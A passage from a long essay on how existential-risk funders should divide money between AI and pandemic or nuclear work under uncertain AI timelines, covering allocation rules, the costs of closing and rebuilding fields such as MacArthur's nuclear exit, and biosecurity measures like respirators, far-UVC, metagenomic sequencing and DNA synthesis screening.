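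The usual remedy is to move every estimate towards the average, and to move it further where the evidence is weaker. Karnofsky mentions such an adjustment for his chicken figures but doesn't know how large it should be. A funder who can estimate the size of its errors should make the adjustment and then integrate over its uncertainty. A funder who can't could reserve a fixed share instead, but this is cruder. It may also correct in the wrong direction, because chance overestimates can favour pandemic work as easily as AI work.

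### Bargains, parliaments and regret

In 2018 Open Philanthropy also considered treating worldviews as if they were people who could make deals. In one deal it imagined, long-term work would receive more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be high, and less if it was low.

In the two-bucket example, the managers would change their plans if they could see each other's. The manager who expects AI late would notice that AI already had most of the money and put the whole 20% into other risks. The other manager would then stop funding those risks. Other risks would end up with 20%, and no negotiated split could be better for both sides, because between 1% and 69%, any money moved to AI makes things better if AI comes soon and worse if it comes late.

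A moral parliament is a thought experiment in which delegates represent each view in proportion to its probability. Under plain majority rule, the 80% who expect AI soon would win every vote, and other risks would get 1% of the budget, less than integration would give them. To prevent this, some versions ask delegates to negotiate as if a lottery weighted by their numbers would decide the outcome. The lottery would give other risks an 80% chance of 1% and a 20% chance of 69%. Both groups would prefer a guaranteed share somewhere in between. Nash's bargaining solution picks the split that maximises the product of the two groups' gains over the lottery, which gives other risks about 12%.

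Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities. Regret is the difference between the best possible result in a given world and the result of the funder's actual plan. Under this rule, the funder chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, the two regrets are equal when other risks get 23% of the budget, and any other share makes one of them larger.

The next table shows how much each rule loses compared with the best possible split, if the right probability of early arrival is 80% or 40%:

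| Rule | Share for other risks | Loss if 80% is right | Loss if 40% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration at 80% | 4.9% | none | 5.6% |
| Parliament with a lottery as fallback | 12% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Two buckets | 14.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Two buckets with visible plans | 20% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Minimax regret | 23% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

Minimax regret looks excellent in the last column, but a funder following it would reserve 23% for late AI even if the chance of early arrival were 99%. The best share would then be 1.1%, and the funder would lose almost 8% of the good it could have done. The recommended share also depends on which worlds the funder lists, since a far-fetched world can produce the largest regret as easily as a likely one.

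Ord illustrates his objection to minimising regret with a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. In *Broad timelines* he writes that he would be "kicking" himself if transformative AI arrived first, but by his odds a book still keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. The objection also applies to a foundation that keeps a pandemic programme because it fears looking foolish in 2045. Fear of embarrassment also pushes funders towards AI, since they don't want to have been funding mask stockpiles when superintelligence arrived.

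Ord doesn't think people should chase the last few percent of expected value no matter what they sacrifice for it. In another interview with Wiblin, he distinguished doing most of the good one can from trying to do the absolute maximum, and he discussed a "moral trade" argument against pursuing narrow goals at the expense of everything else. A funder whose reserve lowered expected value by 1.4% would still be doing nearly the most good it can. That makes the reserve tolerable, but the funder still needs a positive reason to have one.

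### Arbitrary lines, missed deals and single donors

The most damaging technical objection to buckets is that the result depends on where the funder draws the lines. Suppose the funder splits the late world into two equally likely halves, one in which other risk work is worth 2 and one in which it is worth 10. The average is still 6, so integration still gives other risks 4.9%, but with three buckets instead of two, their share falls from 14.6% to 11.4%. Equal shares are even easier to manipulate. A funder with one bucket for early AI and one for late gives half its money to each, but if it separates "late" from "never", those two buckets together get two-thirds.

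Nobody has a principled way to choose the number of buckets. A funder can limit the damage from an arbitrary choice by using few buckets and sizing them by probability. It can also check whether another reasonable division would change the outcome much.

Managers with separate budgets can also miss projects that both would gladly fund together. Suppose one project achieves 10 per unit of money if AI comes soon and nothing if it comes late, a second does the reverse, and a third achieves 9 in either case. Each manager would choose the project that scores 10 in the scenario they plan for. If the manager planning for early AI had 80% of a one-unit budget and the other had 20%, they would achieve 8 if AI came soon and 2 if it came late. If they pooled the money for the third project, they would achieve 9 either way. This loss could easily be larger than any benefit from separate budgets, so managers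 should at least have to show each other their plans and be free to fund projects jointly.

Individuals have little reason to split their resources between worldviews. Karnofsky thought that worldview diversification made no sense for somebody giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* tries to apply it to careers anyway. It suggests jobs that help many causes at once, such as research on which causes to prioritize, or earning money to donate to several. It also accepts that a specialist can contribute to a diverse community. Specializing in this way seems to be enough of a response to uncertainty about timelines.

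One commenter on the post objected that diversifying can't help a person who has no idea whether a cause does good or harm, because that person has no reason to support it at all. The objection is serious for the post's main subject, which is doubt about whether reducing extinction risk is good. It matters much less for doubt about when AI will arrive, because a person with that doubt usually still thinks that preventing a pandemic is good, and is only unsure how much it matters compared with AI work.

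### When a reserve is defensible

If a foundation's decision-makers worry that they are wrong about AI coming soon, and all of them would honestly accept a lower probability, the foundation should use that probability and keep a single budget rather than reserve part of it. It should also count keeping experienced staff as a benefit of pandemic work, instead of adding a reserve to pay for it.

Reserving part of the budget is easier to defend when the foundation has good evidence that it won't adjust its own probability enough. For example, its staff might put the chance of AI arriving late at 5% while well-informed outsiders put it at 30%, with no private evidence to explain the difference. Or the foundation might have promised to be more cautious after each past error and then returned to its old confidence. In such cases, the board could use the outsiders' forecasts to set a minimum for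 spending on other risks, and require staff to justify publicly any lower amount before spending less. The board shouldn't add this minimum if the foundation has already lowered its probability of early AI for the same reason.

The funder also has to be large enough that a field might not survive its departure, but even a small reserve can be useful. In 2016 Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. He saw rapidly diminishing returns to adding more staff. For a foundation that has otherwise moved entirely to AI, one such person with a modest budget would probably be the most valuable part of any reserve.

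None of this justifies a separate bucket when the difference in value is extreme. Karnofsky limited his argument from expected value to worldviews of "reasonably similar overall expected value", and he thought diversification made no sense for someone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest. A funder who concludes, after giving the sceptics proper weight, that the next dollar does a hundred times as much good in AI as in pandemic work should spend it on AI. Most large funders are far less certain of the ratio, and a floor of a few percent gives up little if they turn out to be right about AI.

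## What it costs to close a field and rebuild it

A funder could avoid paying for a small reserve by closing its pandemic and nuclear programmes now and reopening them if AI arrived later than expected. The argument for a hedge assumes that this would go badly because some of the lost capacity would take a long time to rebuild. Economists call this problem hysteresis, which here means that a field does not return to its former state when funding resumes.

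### What a field loses when the money stops

Experts who lose their jobs move to other fields. A nuclear analyst might move into AI policy, and after five years would have a higher salary and out-of-date knowledge of missile programmes. A new grant won't bring that analyst back unless it offers a better job than the one they have.

Training stops too, although the effect takes longer to appear. If universities take no doctoral students in a subject for five years, the field will later have too few mid-career people to run its projects, however much money it has. The experts who leave also take tacit knowledge with them, the practical skill that people can't fully write down and usually learn by working beside someone who has it.

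A field that closes also loses its institutions and government contacts. When a think tank shuts down, the officials who used to take its calls move on, and their successors don't know it. Unofficial talks between American and Russian or Chinese experts depend on many of the same people meeting year after year.

Rebuilding a field may also cost more than building it the first time, because students who have watched older colleagues lose their jobs will want longer contracts or choose a different subject.

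Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, asks how a country could use such losses to make its nuclear disarmament hard to reverse. His answer involves unravelling the network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions behind the weapons, and letting tacit knowledge erode. A foundation that abruptly leaves a field can cause some of the same losses by accident.

### Why it can pay to run at a loss

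*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose selling price follows a random walk, so nobody can predict the next change. The firm pays a lump sum to start production and perhaps another to stop. It has the option to open or close, but using either option has a cost and the price may soon move back, so the firm should wait for a clear signal before acting.

Let *w* be the yearly running cost, *k* the cost of entering, *l* the cost of leaving and *ρ* the interest rate. Dixit's solution is a pair of trigger prices:

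entry trigger > *w* + *ρk*

exit trigger < *w* − *ρl*

When the price is between the two triggers, the firm keeps doing what it was already doing. It can therefore open a factory when the price is high and keep it open after the price falls back to its old level.

The same mathematics applies to a funder if the yearly value of a field's work replaces the price. The table covers a programme that costs $5 million a year. It assumes that the value has no trend and a yearly volatility of 20%, that the interest rate is 5%, and that closing is free.

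| Cost of restarting | Close when yearly value falls below | Restart when it rises above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| $5 million | $3.8 million | $7.1 million |
| $80 million | $3.0 million | $15.9 million |

If restarting costs $80 million, the funder should keep paying $5 million a year for work currently worth only $3.5 million, because the value may recover. Even a restart cost of one year's budget opens a wide gap between the triggers for closing and restarting, which fits Dixit's finding that hysteresis is significant even when these costs are small. Real firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that they stay in business for long periods while losing money.

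The model also limits how much loss a funder should accept. Work that is worth only $1 million a year should close, even though reopening it would cost $80 million. The case for waiting is weaker if bad news tends to last. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, shows that more persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave. Somebody who is nearly certain that AI will arrive within five years sees the fall in the value of slow pandemic work as permanent, so waiting for a recovery is worth little to them.

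### MacArthur's exit from nuclear grantmaking

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, set up a formal nuclear programme in 1984. Over four decades it made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its own history, *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In 2015 it narrowed its goal to ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. The board later decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, as one grantee reported in the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*.

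The foundation decided to leave the field at the end of 2020, after giving just over $100 million in six years, as it recounts in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It spent about $30 million more on a three-year "capstone" and ended the programme in 2024. Russia invaded Ukraine about fourteen months after the decision.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because a newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give around $10 million. An earlier rough calculation, described in Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, had put the gap at over $7 million. Toma was still very confident that the exit would cause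 a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

The yearly totals complicate the story. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question written for forecasters, lists them from a database of grants:

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
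| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Funding fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, while MacArthur was still making grants, so the programme's later closure can't explain all of the fall. Part of it may come from bookkeeping, if donors recorded large multi-year grants in a single year or hadn't yet reported the latest ones.

The best account of what happened to grantees is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), for which evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Through the capstone, MacArthur had given ten "anchor" organisations $12.8 million in flexible support. All ten had taken steps to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half had found some. Most were anxious but hopeful, a couple saw a crisis, and a couple felt confident. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour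 who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, partly because money was short. If newcomers generally leave first, the damage to training will outlast the funding shortage.

MacArthur was leaving several fields at about the same time, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy, in *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear security faced the most acute problems. Some money then came back. In April 2025, Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported a new fund, backed by the Carnegie Corporation, Longview and others, that would spend the $10.2 million over two years. The yearly amount is about a third of MacArthur's old average, and part of it came from donors who were already in the field. Longview's Carl Robichaud hoped people might look back on this as the time when the field "was revitalized".

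So far, the field seems to have contracted painfully, though most of its main organisations expected to survive. The evaluators finished their interviews in the year the programme ended, which was too early to test Toma's forecast of a brain drain. Some of the contraction may have been healthy. Toma wrote that donors can keep a weak group on "philanthropic life-support" for years out of habit or pride, and Founders Pledge agreed that a large funder's departure can help a field by forcing such groups to close.

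### Why written records are not enough

The design of the weapons themselves provides better evidence that knowledge can disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

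The newspaper summary *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives as its main historical evidence that copying the bomb took longer than inventing it. It describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

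These delays had other causes too, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country ruined by war took a massive effort. They accept that someone willing to take short cuts could make a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. Tacit knowledge therefore matters more when a field needs to do difficult work well than when a rough version would do.

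Bomb design is only partly comparable to grantmaking, because a bomb designer has to learn by building, while a policy analyst can learn a good deal about arms control by reading. Laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and inspecting weapons sites are closer to bomb design, because both require practical skills that a manual can't fully teach.

### Pandemic money arrives late and leaves early

Governments tend to pay for pandemic preparedness after a scare and then lose interest. The yearly budget of the US programme that prepares hospitals for disasters fell from about $515 million in the early 2000s to about $265 million in 2019. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September, and until then officials borrowed from money meant for Ebola.

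After spending surged during Covid-19, the United States cut back again. In August 2025 the health department wound down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. In January 2026 the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect, which weakened official contacts that outbreak work depends on.

Broader cuts to American science may do more lasting damage because they affect the next generation of researchers. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) describes reduced hiring for research, dissolved projects and panic over how to pay students and technicians. Foundations have responded with programmes to keep early-career researchers, but warn that they can fill only "gaps, not gulfs". If a private funder leaves biosecurity now, government funding is therefore less likely to sustain the field.

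The Covid-19 vaccines are the best example of a fast recovery. Money for coronavirus vaccines had dried up after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and a team in Texas that had a candidate ready by 2016 couldn't find funds to test it in people. Yet Covid-19 vaccines were in general use less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments spent billions of dollars, and firms could adapt methods they had developed for other diseases.

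This recovery shows that a neglected field can move very fast once it has all the money it needs. But it also depended on a small group of researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and their collaborators, who had kept working on a related coronavirus and found a way to stabilise the protein that the leading vaccines later used. The Manhattan Project recruited thousands of people and built a new weapon in under four years, so a rich government can create a field almost from nothing in an emergency, but a foundation with $80 million can't count on doing the same.

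### When to keep a core

A core is the smallest group that could train others and expand if the money came back. Let *C* be the cost of keeping it, *p* the probability of needing the field again, *R* the cost of rebuilding it from nothing, and *D* the harm done while people rebuild it. The funder should keep the core if

*C* < *p* × (*R* + *D*)

Suppose the core costs $5 million a year for ten years, or $50 million in total, the chance of needing it is 30%, and a rebuild costs $80 million. Keeping the core saves an expected 0.3 × 80 = $24 million on the rebuild, so the expected benefit of avoiding delay must be at least $26 million to justify the rest. Because the delay also has only a 30% chance of happening, it would have to do at least 26/0.3, or about $87 million, of harm. If it would do less, the funder should close the field.

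The 30% happens to fall in the middle of the range that the evidence supports for the probability that AI arrives late or never, but it is a different probability. Even if AI arrives early, a pandemic could make the field necessary first, and another funder might preserve the field if AI arrives late. Several effective-altruist bodies have recently moved towards AI, so it is riskier to assume that another funder will stay.

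Two features of real programmes make the core easier to justify. First, the core does useful work before any rebuilding. If that work is worth $2 million a year, the net cost falls to $30 million and the break-even harm to $20 million. Second, the funder can stop paying if AI arrives. With a 50% chance of that happening after five years, the expected cost of the original core is $37.5 million and the break-even harm is $45 million.

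Discounting changes the result when the need comes late. Future costs are discounted because the funder could invest the money in the meantime, and this doesn't require treating later deaths as less important. The next table returns to the original example, with the $5 million paid at the end of each of the ten years.

| Yearly discount rate | Break-even harm if the need comes after 10 years | If it comes after 5 years |
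|---|---|---|
| 0% | $87 million | $87 million |
| 2% | $102 million | $85 million |
| 5% | $130 million | $84 million |

Discounting makes the core harder to justify if the need comes after ten years, because the funder pays most of the costs well before it gets any benefit, but it hardly matters if the need comes halfway through that period.

The harm from the delay is the hardest part to estimate. For a funder choosing between the core and AI, a harm worth $87 million is one as bad as losing what $87 million would achieve in AI. In the earlier comparison with invented numbers, $10 million for AI safety cut existential risk by 64 chances in a million. At that rate, the delay would have to add about 0.055 percentage points of existential risk, or 0.011 points a year if rebuilding takes five years. This is about a third of Ord's average yearly risk from engineered pandemics, so a biosecurity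 core could meet the standard if the full field would have prevented a third of that risk. It is more than ten times Ord's entire yearly risk from nuclear war, so the case for a nuclear core has to rest on the current value of its work, on the other dangers that a war would make worse, or on the deaths in a war that humanity survived.

That is a real problem for nuclear work, but averages don't show how suddenly the need can arise. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon recalls that as the Soviet Union dissolved, nobody had a plan for securing loose nuclear weapons until experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution devised one. MacArthur and Carnegie had provided much of the funding for this kind of work. Krepon was an arms-control analyst arguing for more such funding, so he had a reason to pick a success. Even so, a foundation that had closed the field in 1985 could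 hardly have rebuilt it in time.

### Objections to keeping a core

Every field has experts who would be hard to replace, but the rule doesn't justify preserving every field, because the probability of need varies so much. At 1% instead of 30%, the same $50 million core makes sense only if rebuilding and delay together would cost at least $5 billion. Existential-risk funders have so far lost little by dropping nanotechnology. Each field's advocates will tend to exaggerate the chance that the world will need it, so somebody outside the field should estimate *p*. Hysteresis also applies to AI safety, so a funder who breaks up an AI research team to pay for a pandemic core may find that team just as hard to reassemble.

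Another objection is that AI will make rebuilding cheap. It could help newcomers learn a subject, search old records and do much of the routine research. If it cut the cost of rebuilding from $80 million to $20 million, the break-even harm would rise from $87 million to about $147 million, and a faster rebuild would also reduce the harm. This is the most serious objection for research that is mainly reading, writing and computing.

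A hedge is useful mainly in futures where AI has disappointed, and those are the futures where AI will help least with rebuilding a field. A very capable AI could explain the history of an arms-control treaty to a new analyst, but it couldn't give a Russian official ten years' experience of dealing with that analyst. The American weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, didn't remove the need for human judgement. Their view is three decades old, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

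A core can also be too small to be useful. The rule assumes that the core saves the whole cost of rebuilding and prevents all the harm of delay. If it achieves only half of that, the break-even harm in the example rises from $87 million to $253 million. At $200,000 a person, $5 million a year would employ 25 people, which might be enough for one specialised subject. Spreading the same money across ten institutions, with two or three people each, could produce the life-support that Toma warned about, where everybody is too busy writing grant applications to train a successor. A funder that can't afford a working core in both biosecurity and nuclear policy should probably choose one.

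### What is slow to rebuild

The times in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that ordinary grant money returns without a wartime effort.

| Capacity | Time to restore | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and other standard equipment | Months to two years | Factory space |
| Public campaigns, literature reviews, general operations staff | Months to a year | Recruitment |
| Vaccine research using established methods | One to three years | Finding specialists who are still active |
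| Senior researchers in a narrow subject | Ten years or more | Training, followed by experience |
| Hands-on laboratory or inspection skills | Three to ten years | Finding somebody to teach them |
| Trusted contacts with foreign governments | Ten years or more, if at all | Repeated dealings with the same people |

Hysteresis doesn't justify keeping a core for the upper rows, though a funder may have other reasons to buy masks today. The work in the lower rows depends more on people than on equipment, and a few salaries can sustain it as long as experienced staff have real work to do and younger colleagues to teach. Continuous records, such as monthly disease samples from the same places, are cheap to restart, but funding in 2035 can't fill in the years when nobody sampled.

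## Choosing projects that pay off whether AI comes soon or late

A funder that keeps some money in pandemic and nuclear work still has to choose which projects to support. A mask stockpile could be ready in two or three years, while a new academic discipline needs about ten before its graduates hold positions of responsibility. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, only the stockpile could have helped by then.

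### Five tests

1. How soon does the project first reduce a risk? For a funder with a five-year median and an 80% range of 1.7 to 15 years, the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived is 86% after two years, 50% after five and 21% after ten.
2. How long does the effect last, and does it need new money to continue?
3. Does the project work against an attacker who has help from AI, as well as against older threats?
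4. Could the funder postpone it cheaply? If the same thing will cost the same in 2035, only the risk between now and then justifies buying it today.
5. Could it do harm, either if AI comes soon or if it comes late?

The answers don't add up to a score, because a bad enough answer to the last question can rule out a project on its own. A project that passes all five questions may still achieve too little for its cost.

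### Respirators

The first part of the biosecurity plan from Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving is the elastomeric respirator, a rubber half-face mask with replaceable filters. According to *The four pillars*, which sets out the plan, a typical one blocks 99% of particles, costs less than $50, works for six months without a filter change and can be stored for more than ten years. If two people both wear one that also filters exhaled air, the effects multiply, and only about one particle in 10,000 gets from one person's lungs to the other's. The filter catches particles whatever pathogen they carry, so the masks should work as well against an AI-designed virus as against influenza.

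*The four pillars* proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for people who have to leave home to run power stations, waterworks and hospitals. Estimates of how many such workers the United States needs range from 12 to 45 million. The proposed budget is less than $500 million, which would require a price below $17 per respirator. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year if they last ten years. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5 each.

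Reusable masks look much cheaper than disposable ones. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) estimated that a pandemic stockpile for the health workers who serve a million people would cost $74,000–127,000 a year with reusable elastomeric respirators and $512,000–1,001,000 with disposable ones. The reusable stockpile costs less because about 10,600 masks can replace six million disposables. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) adds that a country relying on disposables has to buy them during the emergency, when everyone else is competing for the same foreign supply.

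The 2027 target looks optimistic. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy*, a project proposal, allows two to three years for a campaign to persuade one government to commit to a stockpile. Respirators also have to be close to the people who need them. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* suggests that operators who receive federal preparedness money should keep at least one respirator per critical worker at the workplace.

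Laboratories can measure what a mask filters, but nobody has tested whether millions of workers would wear one properly for months. Workers would also need clean rooms where they could take their masks off to eat and sleep. Some preparation costs very little. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) recommends plans for using protective equipment that private companies already own, changing shift schedules and housing workers on site.

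A funder loses little by postponing the purchase until a pandemic begins, and then it is too late. The case for buying now therefore depends on the risk of a pandemic over the next ten or twenty years. If AI soon makes pathogens easier to design, that risk is substantial on either timeline.

### Cleaning the air

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, inactivates microbes, but its wavelength is short enough that it hardly penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a 2022 experiment in which the lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4%. Ordinary ventilation would need to replace the air 184 times an hour to match that, while American guidance for workplaces is five air changes an hour.

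Results in occupied buildings are much less clear. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes over six months. One home had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, one had them in its common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections treated in hospital than the homes without lamps. The home that also had lamps in bedrooms had 31% fewer, but the margin of error ran from 77% fewer to about twice as many.

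There is no obvious reason why adding lamps would make them less effective. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and the home with the impressive result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. One researcher was affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

Randomised trials of other air-cleaning methods have been disappointing. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested conventional ultraviolet units, which disinfect air as it passes through them, in the shared areas of four Australian care homes, switching them on and off in six-week periods. Infections were 9% lower with the units on, a difference that chance could easily explain. An analysis they added later found 12.2% fewer infections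 a week. They had designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

British researchers gave portable air filters to 48 care homes, compared those homes with 47 others, and found no benefit. But CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that a home counted as compliant if its filters ran at least 20% of the time, and that staff mostly kept them on the lowest setting because of the noise. Two outside experts calculated that the filters changed the air only once or twice an hour. The trial is therefore weak evidence about filtration, though it is good evidence about what happens when busy care homes are given small, noisy machines.

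Noise also affects the cost. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, Kaufman modelled the five-year cost of each extra hourly air change. In a 30-square-metre room, a $500 far-UVC lamp and the best filter both came to $53. Running the filter at half speed, so that people could tolerate the noise, doubled its cost to $106. In a room eight times as large, the lamp came to $230 and the filter to $848. Damon Binder, whose analysis Kaufman was criticising, accepted that lamps do better in large rooms but thought Kaufman might be exaggerating how much cleaning a filter loses at lower speeds.

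Filters have an advantage against unfamiliar pathogens because they catch particles of a given size, whatever those particles contain. Ultraviolet light works much better on some microbes than on others. Kaufman's lamp gave the equivalent of about 12 air changes an hour against the median microbe in a set of 25, but the figure ranged from 0.4 to 44. An attacker with AI might look for a pathogen near the bottom of that range.

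A school can install a lamp within weeks, but fitting out a large share of a country's buildings would take many years. The only evidence of population-wide benefits comes from models, such as MRC-IDE's simulations of lamps in the places where people are most likely to infect each other. For now a funder would probably do more good by paying for trials than for mass installation. Works in Progress explains that no manufacturer wants to pay for research that would benefit its competitors equally.

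Better evidence should come from a French trial of conventional ultraviolet, described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, which uses 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Some devices contain a hidden filter that blocks the light, so neither staff nor residents can tell which ones work. A Canadian trial, listed in Veeva's *Far-UVC light devices in long-term care facilities to reduce infections*, tested far-UVC itself by randomising homes. Such trials should also measure harm, because far-UVC can produce ozone. Kristensen and colleagues expanded their monitoring for that reason.

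*The four pillars* also suggests a cheaper emergency measure, a guide to help ordinary people turn a building into a clean space within two weeks. They would use household insulation as filters and furnace fans to push air through it. Developing the guide would cost perhaps $5–10 million a year. The idea is untested, but a trial with a few dozen volunteers would quickly show whether it is practical.

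### Early warning from genetic sequencing

Masks and clean rooms help only if people know there is a threat. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or nasal swabs, instead of looking for one known germ. Analysts can then search for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. This could reveal a virus that hospitals would miss because it spreads for months before making anyone ill.

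*The four pillars* calls for warning at least a month before most of the world would be infected. It assumes a fast pathogen, with cases doubling every three days, and calculates that a system would have to detect it when about 0.1% of people, or some eight million, had been infected. Nine doublings later, after 27 days, half the world would be infected. If collecting samples, sequencing them and convincing a government took two weeks, only 13 days would remain to hand out masks. The same system would be far more useful against a pathogen whose cases doubled every ten days, because those nine doublings would take three months.

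These are calculations, and the proposed budget of just under $100 million a year is a target for a programme that doesn't yet exist at that scale. Snyder-Beattie and Alley's earlier list, *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, included an early detection centre. They thought most projects on the list could cut catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1% of its current level, but they were much less confident about exactly how each would do so.

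*The four pillars* expects AI to favour the defender, since checking whether something is dangerous should be easier than designing it. That seems plausible for a pathogen that has to spread widely to do harm, because its growth makes it detectable even if its sequence is unfamiliar. However, the protection ends when funding ends, and nobody can collect the missed samples later. The main danger is false alarms, because a few expensive ones could lead officials to ignore the next warning.

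### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order stretches of synthetic DNA online and assemble them into genes or whole viruses. Screening is meant to stop somebody from ordering a weapon this way. The supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and, if there is a match, investigates the customer before making anything.

On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening compulsory for part of the market. According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Machines that print DNA in the laboratory must not run any job that a verified screening program hasn't approved. Offenders can lose federal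 funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new American rules on synthetic DNA still don't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, reports the biologist Kevin Esvelt's warning that an attacker could buy short fragments from several suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules don't cover DNA printers already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch. Foreign suppliers may be less of a gap than they seem, since *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that they may adopt American standards in order to sell to American customers.

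AI could weaken DNA screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything in the database. The DNA supplier he runs already screens and would benefit from a law requiring its competitors to do the same, but his technical concern is sound. Screening therefore needs constant testing and improvement, and NTI notes that the government agency responsible will do this work only if it has the money.

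Screening is cheap compared with a stockpile and can start to work quickly once governments require it, but they have been slow to do so. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the concern to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals. Companies were voluntarily using screening software within a few years. The first binding American rule came 24 years after the experiment. Two bills in Congress would extend it to all suppliers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A modest grant to help pass that law could be among the best options for somebody who expects AI soon.

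A detailed list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker if it leaked. Screening might also push attackers towards other weapons. A discussion under *Focus on broad and passive defense technologies* suggests that switching from biological to chemical weapons would usually lower the overall risk, because chemicals can't spread from person to person.

### Food without sunlight, and refuges

Climate models suggest that soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for several years. Most of the deaths would then come from hunger, many of them in countries not involved in the war. Stockpiling enough food would be expensive. A person needs roughly 220 kilograms of grain a year, so at $250 a tonne, a one-year reserve for eight billion people would cost about $440 billion, not counting storage.

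The alternative is to plan how to produce food with little sun. Companies already make protein from bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen. Factories could also extract sugar from wood, coastal countries could grow seaweed on ropes, and farmers could move hardy crops closer to the equator. Each of these works on some scale today. Researchers have only models to estimate whether countries could expand them fast enough after a nuclear war, with trade and electricity disrupted. A few million dollars would pay for pilot projects and national plans, perhaps within two or three years. Microbes in sealed tanks might also feed people if an engineered disease destroyed crops.

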